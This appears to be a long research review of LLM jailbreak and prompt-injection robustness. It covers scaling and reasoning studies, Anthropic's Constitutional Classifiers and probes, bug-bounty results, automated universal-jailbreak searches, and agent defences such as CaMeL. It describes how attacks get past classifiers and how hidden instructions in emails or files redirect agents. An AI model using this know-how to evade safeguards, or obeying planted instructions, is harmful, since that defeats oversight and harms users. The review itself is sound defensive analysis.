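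These attacks often take less computation than the ones that certificates cover. On Qwen2.5 7B, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed about 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate with optimised suffixes of 20 tokens. An attack in which another model rewrites the request needed 39 trillion, and ready-made templates needed 23 trillion. Some templates add only a little text, which erase-and-check could cover, but others encode the request or wrap it in a long role-play. A certificate against short suffixes would therefore block the attack that takes the most computation but leave open others that take less.

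Defenders of certificates can reply that a certificate, though narrow, is the only kind of guarantee that no later attack can overturn, as long as its assumptions hold. New attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr's team retested, but no attack can change a smoothed classifier's answer within its certified radius, apart from the small statistical chance that the radius was wrong. Kumar and colleagues also note that erase-and-check covers the way well-known automated attacks such as GCG add text, if the added text is short enough.

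This reply is convincing when the attacker really can't go beyond the defined set. Someone writing freely to a chatbot has no such limit, so today's certificates can't establish that a chatbot resists jailbreaks in general. Other guarantees come from the design of the surrounding system, which can restrict what a model can do even after an attack on it succeeds.

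## Whether larger models, longer reasoning and newer versions resist attack better

No robustness proof yet covers a chatbot that accepts free text, so it matters whether models become harder to attack as developers improve them in other ways. Developers make models larger, let them reason longer before answering, and replace them with new versions every few months, and researchers have tested whether each of these changes makes models more robust.

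### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models from two open-weight families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. In most tests they turned the models into classifiers that decided, for example, whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. With a classifier it is clear whether an attack has worked, and even very small models do well on most of these tasks when not under attack.

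All three attacks added a short string of tokens to the input. One tried random tokens, and the other two, GCG and BEAST, searched for tokens that would change the model's answer. GCG used the model's gradients, while BEAST needed only its outputs.

Without safety training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

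Robustness did rise steadily with size when Howe and colleagues sent harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5. Those models had already had safety training, and the researchers think larger models learn more from the same amount of it. Their experiments with adversarial training support this. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained a classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary inputs. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computation overall.

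The larger models were also more robust to a slightly different attack. After training on attack strings at the end of the input, they kept most of their robustness when the string came 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, the training didn't reliably help models of any size.

To compare attackers with defenders, let *D* be the computation a defender spends on adversarial training, and *A* the computation an attacker needs for a success rate of 2%. For a model of a given size, *A* grew roughly as

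$$A \propto D^{s}$$

with *s* below 1 at every size the team studied. If *s* were 0.5, a defender who doubled *D* would raise the attacker's costs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled his spending would succeed more often. Defenders did even worse against attacks that they hadn't trained on.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a large enough model could take more computation than defending it. But this extrapolates a long way from their results, because they ran adversarial training only on models of up to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. They also note that methods that take less computation, such as latent adversarial training, could reduce the attacker's advantage.

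Larger models look more robust partly because they take more computation to run. Attacks on Qwen2.5 classifiers took similar numbers of steps at every size, but each step took more computation on a larger model. This also explains most of the twentyfold increase in computation that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured for a gradient-based attack on Qwen2.5 chat models. The largest model they tested has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step takes about 14 times as much computation.

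The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared leading models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks submitted to a public competition. GPQA scores were a poor predictor of how easily people could break a model's safeguards, with a linear fit accounting for only about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097).

The comparison uses one benchmark and one competition, and it measures capability rather than size. It also doesn't control for defensive effort, so large differences in safety training could hide a modest benefit from capability. The Institute points out that capability can also help an attacker. If a model understands an obscure language or code and the weaker model monitoring it does not, the attacker can use it to get past the monitor.

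### How longer reasoning could help

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can let it write more or fewer of them. During these steps, the model can work out the intent behind an input, recall the rule that applies, and check whether its planned answer would break that rule. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method trains models to reason this way about written safety rules.

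In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how longer reasoning, without extra training against the attacks, affected the robustness of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models from 2024. They note that a model can follow a safety rule under attack only if it can tell instructions from data, a clear rule exists, and the model knows the rule and can apply it to unfamiliar inputs. Their experiments test only whether the models can apply the rule.

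In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled the block and used it to try to get a particular wrong answer. In one transcript, the model's reasoning includes the option of giving the attacker's answer, then returns to the instruction to ignore the block.

The attack success rate in these tests fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, for any fixed amount of attacker effort. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted in a web page. Longer reasoning also helped against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks.

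Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each set on the other levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
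| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest, but 23 attempts are still not many for a determined attacker.

### Where longer reasoning did not help

Longer reasoning made little difference when another language model could freely reword harmful requests. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning tested. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the scoring than to o1, because once the attacker had removed the harmful intent from a request, answering it often no longer broke OpenAI's policy. That is a fair criticism of the measurement, but real attackers also ask for dangerous information in innocent words, and reasoning longer about a policy doesn't help if the policy doesn't cover such requests.

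Altered images were another exception. Pictures that other researchers had designed to fool Google's Bard had a 46% attack success rate against a version of o1 with vision, and the largest amount of reasoning shown reduced this only to 39%.

Attackers could also target the reasoning itself. Some inputs made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. At most reasoning levels, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. Developers can monitor for unusually short or long reasoning.

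Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Each model had instructions from the developer to ignore any other instructions in the data. QwQ-32B ignored those other instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. But longer reasoning barely changed how often models refused openly harmful requests.

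Wu's team also studied attackers who can read the model's reasoning, as anyone running an open-weight model can. Longer reasoning then gives the model more chances to reveal something it should withhold. If each token has a 0.01% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When the team scored the reasoning itself, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% with the shortest reasoning to below 20% with the longest. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A password that appears in the reasoning has already leaked, but an attacker who wants to change the final answer gains nothing if the model ultimately rejects the planted instruction. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models use tools while they reason.

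### Why the results differ

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. A model can't apply a rule to an input it has misinterpreted, however long it reasons.

One test of this used three models that process both images and text. The models had to describe a picture and ignore any writing in it, while an attacker with access to the weights altered the pixels. Adding an instruction to ignore the writing made the attack much harder against the model with the most adversarial training. The instruction made little difference for a model with less of this training and did not help a model with none.

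A reasoning model likewise gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. Given one altered photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model wrote that the snout was absent and gave the wrong answer.

This explanation works well for altered images but less well for harmful requests in plain English, which models generally understand. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) propose instead that whether a model will refuse is mostly settled before it starts to reason. They studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier used a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse. Its balanced accuracy was 76%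 to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

An early decision can still be a good one, since many requests are obviously harmful or harmless. So Ri and colleagues also compared each model's answers with reasoning on and off. The usual decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of request. Where decisions changed, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models complied more with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. The study didn't examine jailbreaks directly, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

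Other recent results on longer reasoning are mixed. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that attacks on three DeepSeek-R1 models succeeded more often with longer reasoning and least often with reasoning switched off. But Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found that more reasoning led models to refuse more often when they had to infer a harmful aim from a long document.

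The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) reports that models that refused had devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety, and that this share fell as attacks became more complex. This is only a correlation, however. If Ri and colleagues are right that the decision usually comes before the reasoning, a model that is about to refuse would write more about safety anyway.

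### Newer versions

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The test set contained 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open-weight model without safeguards wrote the attacks and saw only the target's output text. Five judge models, each from a different company, reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four judges found the answer harmful.

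Two of the attacks were iterative. One tried several rewordings of a request at once, and the other revised a prompt after each refusal. A persuasion attack reworded each request once, without feedback. The static attacks used six fixed disguises, such as encoding the request.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over several rewordings | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated revision of a prompt | 7.7% | 4.7% (incomplete) | not tested |
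| Persuasion, one rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static disguises | 0.2% | under 0.1% | not tested |

Static disguises hardly worked any more. The table slightly understates how well they did, because it counts each of the six disguises as a separate attempt but counts a search with many prompts as one. Static disguises produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, so they worked on at most 1% of the requests, still far below the rate for the search. About half of the successful iterative searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step.

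Robustness didn't improve steadily from one version to the next. On the two attacks that all three models faced, the combined success rate fell from 5.8% for Opus 4.8 to 2.7% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Yet on requests that endanger children, one of the most serious categories, the search succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than against Fable 5 (10.2%).

Fable 5 also gave an empty reply in 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded about 10% of the time against both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 12% against Fable 5.1. Among these attempts, Fable 5 still resisted persuasion much better. An empty reply stops an attack, so the rates in the table are the better measure of protection. But the study included no harmless requests, so Fable 5's lower rates may have come with more false refusals.

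Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, which seriously weakens the comparison. Franco argues that a better attacker would have raised the success rate of both kinds of attack about equally. This is doubtful, since persuasion allows only one try and may depend more on the attacker's skill than a search with feedback does. Franco also argues that the two Fable models did equally well against the search once empty replies are left out, but the study's own figures, 9.7% and 12.1%, contradict this. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show how much the change of attacker affected the results.

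The ranking also depends on the judging rule. Fable 5 did best under every rule, but Opus 4.8 would have done worse than Fable 5.1 if the agreement of one or two judges had been enough. The study didn't model the filters and monitoring that companies add to their products.

Newer versions of other developers' models have also improved in some cases and worsened in others. In Fu's tests with the longest documents, the average share of safe replies rose from 61% for GPT-5.1 to 78% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

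### Scale and effort

The same model can resist some kinds of harmful request better than others, and its size and general ability cannot explain the difference because they don't change between requests. The UK AI Security Institute often found it much easier to jailbreak a model for other purposes than for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single small model varied up to fivefold between categories of harm. Defensive effort probably explains part of this variation, and some harmful requests are also easier to tell apart from harmless ones.

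Further training can also weaken a model's defences. The developers of Tulu 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, released a version after each stage of training. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the model was most robust after the stage that taught it to imitate good answers, when ready-made templates succeeded on 50% of harmful requests within ten queries. The templates succeeded on 90% after two more stages, which trained the model on people's preferences and on tasks with checkable answers.

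Scale seems mainly to make a developer's work on defence more effective. Larger models learned more from each round of adversarial training, and longer reasoning helped most when the model had a clear rule and could still understand the attacked input. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. It links such progress to better safety training, closer monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses.

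## Classifiers that screen what goes into and out of a model

A developer can also protect a model without changing it, by adding a safeguard classifier. This is a separate model, or a probe on the main model's internal activity, that detects and blocks harmful exchanges. The stand-alone injection detectors that Nasr's team broke work in a similar way, but they look for planted instructions rather than dangerous content. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a system, its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

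### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation. It starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which content is allowed. A recipe for mustard is allowed, for example, but a recipe for mustard gas is not. Anthropic turns the rules into classifiers in three steps:

1. Claude uses the rules to write a large number of requests and answers, some harmless and some harmful.
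2. Anthropic varies these examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. It trains two classifiers on the results, one for inputs and one for outputs, and adds harmless requests from a contractor to reduce false refusals.

The input classifier checks the request, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

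Rewriting examples in the style of known jailbreaks means training on a fixed list of attacks, which did not protect StruQ or Meta-SecAlign against new ones. The output classifier depends less on that list because it has to recognise a dangerous answer, not the prompt that produced it. Anthropic can also update the classifiers quickly by revising the rules to cover a new attack and generating fresh examples.

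### The tests of February 2025 and what the classifiers cost

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Participants received ten forbidden questions and had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to answer all of them in detail with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, for a reward of up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation for everyday use.

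Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Some of the jailbreak prompts were meant to evade classifiers, but Anthropic had prepared them all in advance, so the 4.4% doesn't show how well the system would work against people who adapt to it.

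In a week-long public demonstration, 339 people tried to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, over about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses it found.

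### Judging an answer together with its question

Further testing showed that when two classifiers each see only one side of a conversation, attackers could split up or disguise harmful content so that the request and the answer each looked harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer in the context of the request. It checks the request first, then keeps checking the exchange as the model writes.

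Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. On science questions from GPQA, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The contextual classifier took about 50% more computation than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, the team put a classifier about a third the size in front of it. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the large one, which decides whether to refuse. The small one can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing.

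If the large classifier uses one unit of computation per exchange, the two stages together use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, with the first stage accounting for 77% of the total. The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the single contextual classifier, but a factor of three came from updating the large classifier and the software around it, so the first stage contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

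### Linear probes

Since the first stage now accounted for most of the computation, the team looked for one that needed less. A linear probe reuses the internal values, ψ*ₜ*, that the main model's layers have already computed at each token *t*. It multiplies each value by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant *b* to give the score *W*ᵀψ*ₜ* + *b*, where *W* holds the weights. A higher score means the exchange looks more harmful.

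A single odd token can get a high score in a harmless conversation. During training, the probe therefore averages the scores of the last *M* tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k}+b\big)$$

The team used *M* = 16. A standard function converts the average score into a probability of harm, with a score of 0 meaning 50%. Suppose one token scores 10 and the fifteen before it score −2 each. That token alone would give a probability of almost 100%, but the average is −1.25, which gives 22%. Sixteen consecutive tokens scoring 2 each give 88%. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

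Another difficulty is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to classify an exchange before it ends. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words. If every position counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give that shared opening about a 50% probability of being harmful, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

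The team therefore weighted the loss at each position in proportion to *e* to the power *z̄ₜ*/τ, with τ = 1. Positions that look harmless then count for very little, so the probe can score the opening low with little penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, which is appropriate because a single alarm during deployment blocks the rest of the answer.

Probes need very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

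The team tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The attack success rate was about 1.4%, almost as low as with a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. This takes about 40 times less computation than the single contextual classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

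### How many exchanges the new system flags

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in the background on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals.

The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% came from a small sample and an earlier version. Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the two-classifier design refused 0.073% of production traffic, or 730 in a million. From that baseline, refusals fell by about a third. The single contextual classifier and the two-stage version refused even less, at 380 and 360 in a million. Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals should be lower than any of these figures.

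### What the vulnerability counts can show

People attacked all four systems in bug-bounty programmes, again with eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution.

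| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Single contextual classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | below 0.001–0.028 |

The measured rate halved with the contextual classifier and was lowest for the final system, but all the intervals overlap. Systems with overlapping intervals can still differ, so a direct comparison is a better test. Testers found 15 vulnerabilities in the first two systems together, and the contextual classifier received about a quarter of the queries. If the two systems were equally easy to break, testers would find two or fewer of the 15 in the contextual classifier about 25% of the time. The same calculation for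 the first and last systems gives about 15%. The differences could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is weaker still because the queries are not independent. One tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea, and an idea that works may produce several of the reported vulnerabilities. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the old system came from five distinct ideas, for example, the upper limit of its interval would be 2.3 times the measured rate instead of 1.7 times. Counting testers or distinct ideas would give a more realistic margin of error than counting queries.

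Anthropic also changed the programme for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, gave testers sample questions with scoring rubrics, and made queries free instead of charging them to a limited credit. The samples and higher reward should have helped testers find vulnerabilities, but free queries may have encouraged careless ones, which lower the number of vulnerabilities found per query.

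Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if testers found one every 3,700 hours on average, as in the public demonstration, they would still find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. Participants in the bounty programme for the two-stage version also found none, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools. The savings in computation are much better established than the gain in robustness.

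### Hours of expert work

In two tests by the UK AI Security Institute, experts tried to jailbreak systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The first test took 10 minutes because a publicly known vulnerability still worked. The second took more than seven hours and required the experts to develop a new jailbreak. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

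It has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The comparison gives one time for each of two unnamed systems, so it shows that large improvements are possible but not how common they are. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's red-teaming, Davies (2025) calls expert time a rough measure and reports that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improved. The same experts would presumably break an old system faster today, so their times may understate how much defences have improved.

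### An automated attack, and the case for watching many queries at once

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated method had found universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The search took 660,000 queries and cost $330 in one case, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 in the other. Both searches used accounts exempt from bans.

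Defenders respond that an attacker's many queries can give him away. A classifier that judges each exchange separately lets an attacker keep trying, but counting flags across exchanges can reveal the attack. Suppose a developer reviews every account with at least five flags in 100 exchanges. If flags fell at random on 0.05% of ordinary exchanges, an innocent account would have about a 2.3 in a billion chance of reaching that limit. An attacker whose queries the classifier keeps blocking would reach it almost immediately.

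However, flags are not randomly distributed among users. A toxicologist may ask many questions close to a forbidden topic, so a developer needs further checks before banning anyone. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts, so counting flags per account may not be enough. The Institute doubts that better classifiers alone would stop the method, because they judge one exchange at a time. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, and gives bans after repeated flags as one example.

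Developers can also patch weaknesses quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI developed countermeasures to this method after the Institute shared its results with them. But the method is a general way of finding jailbreaks, so blocking the ones already found doesn't prevent attackers from using it to find others.

The Institute adds that the method took months to develop, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. That much work would deter most people, though perhaps not a well-funded group. Because the accounts were exempt from bans, the experiment doesn't show how much bans and monitoring across queries would have helped.

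### Tests since February 2026

The Institute's researchers later took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the safeguards against cyber misuse in a newer model, GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (May 2026). The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had provided for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify the final version.

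The broadest comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a July test by the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five domains.

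| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including Constitutional Classifiers at Anthropic and similar safeguards at OpenAI. This is plausible, but each product was tested as a whole, so the results don't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of safety training.

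All the attacks were static, meaning they were prepared in advance and did not adapt to the system's responses. None of the 1,000 random combinations worked, which suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations would. With more than 100 million possible combinations, up to 300,000 could still work. GPT-5.5 also withstood all 1,500 attacks, though the UK AI Security Institute had broken an earlier version of its cyber safeguards in six hours. A system can therefore block every prepared attack and still be vulnerable to experts who adapt to it, although OpenAI's updates to the safeguards may also have helped GPT-5.5 withstand the attacks.

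The results don't conflict with Franco's finding that Fable 5 gave harmful answers to about 5% of requests under an iterative search. That search looked for a new prompt for each request, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a domain.

Developers also can't count on jailbreaks making a model much less useful to an attacker. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using harmless biology questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much more capable Opus 4.6, with the most reasoning allowed, lost only 7.7%. The loss was larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task with tools, the loss averaged 40% for a version of Opus 4.6. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, conclude that safety arguments for leading models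 should not rely on this loss.

### Topics and models that classifiers leave unprotected

Classifiers protect only against the harms their developers trained them to detect, and the strongest protection is mostly against biological misuse. Davies describes a model that his team broke in about five hours for biological requests but in about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Timm's team found a similar imbalance when comparing two versions of Grok. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer version did no better in the other four domains.

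This is partly because a developer can restrict a topic more strictly if it has few harmless uses, as the UK AI Security Institute notes. Security professionals often need the same information as people who break into computers, so a strict cybersecurity classifier would obstruct much legitimate work.

Classifiers face a more basic limit when a model's weights are released, because people who download the model can run it without them and easily remove its trained refusals. The developer cannot monitor their queries or patch the copies they already have.

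Removing dangerous material from the training data could offer some protection that stays with the weights. An October 2026 entry in the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that this worked for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact. But the protection did not necessarily last if someone trained the models further.

Safeguards on closed models can still delay misuse until open-weight models catch up. In a summer 2026 comparison of cyber abilities, the Institute found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

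## Protecting agents from instructions hidden in their data

Safeguard classifiers screen for dangerous content, but a prompt injection is usually an instruction to do something ordinary, such as forward an email. The instruction is harmful only because it comes from an outsider rather than the user. Injections matter most for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that search a mailbox or transfer money.

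### Why agents are hard to protect

Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, so an agent reads the user's request and everything its tools return as one stream of text. It can't simply ignore instructions in its data, because users often want it to act on the data. One user task in AgentDojo, the set of simulated assistants that Nasr's team used, is to pay a bill saved in a file. The agent has to take the payee and the amount from the file, but it should ignore any instruction there to send money to someone else.

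An agent that follows a planted instruction acts on it, whereas a chatbot only writes a bad answer, which the user can still reject. The user may not notice the agent's action, since most people read only its final message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks for urgent emails. A planted instruction makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

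### AgentDojo's tasks and scores

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated four settings: an office suite with email, calendar and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The office suite had 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9, which gives

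$$40\cdot 6 + 21\cdot 5 + 20\cdot 7 + 16\cdot 9 = 629$$

test cases. The office suite now has 14 attacker goals, which raises the total to 949.

AgentDojo measures useful work as the share of user tasks the agent completes, with or without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Program code checks both by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards, for instance to see if money has left the account. Debenedetti's team did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

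The two scores need to be read together, because an incompetent agent can look secure. In 2024, more capable models were easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker ones often failed at the attacker's goal even when they tried to carry it out. No model at the time completed more than 66% of the user tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 89% in tests by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*

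### One task in CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads the data but can't use tools. CaMeL does not depend on a model recognising an attack.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a short plan. In the example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a work channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

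1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a three-line program in a restricted version of Python: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
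3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which returns an email address. The address inherits the labels of the messages, and the privileged model doesn't see it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule for the sending tool. The rule takes into account the recipient, the text and their labels, and either allows or refuses the call.

An attacker might post an instruction in the channel to forward the company's files. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the program has no line that forwards files.

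The attacker could instead post a false address for Bob. The quarantined model may return it, and the program will then follow its plan but send the message to the wrong person. Only the rule in step 4 can prevent this. A rule against recipients taken from untrusted text would stop the attack, but it would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. A narrower rule could block only messages containing private data that the recipient has no right to read. The attacker would still learn the time of the meeting, but he couldn't obtain a customer's file this way.

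### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity. Let *u* be the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Let *d* be the untrusted data, including whatever the quarantined model extracts from it. The privileged model turns *u* into a program π*ᵤ*, and the agent's tool calls are

$$a = \pi_u(d)$$

An attacker can change *d* but not π*ᵤ*, so no injection can add a tool call that the program doesn't already contain. This holds however persuasive the injection is, provided the interpreter works correctly and the request is trustworthy. A user who pastes an attacker's text into the request loses this protection.

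CaMeL also guarantees that every tool call satisfies the rules, but someone has to write those rules, and a call that no rule forbids will go ahead.

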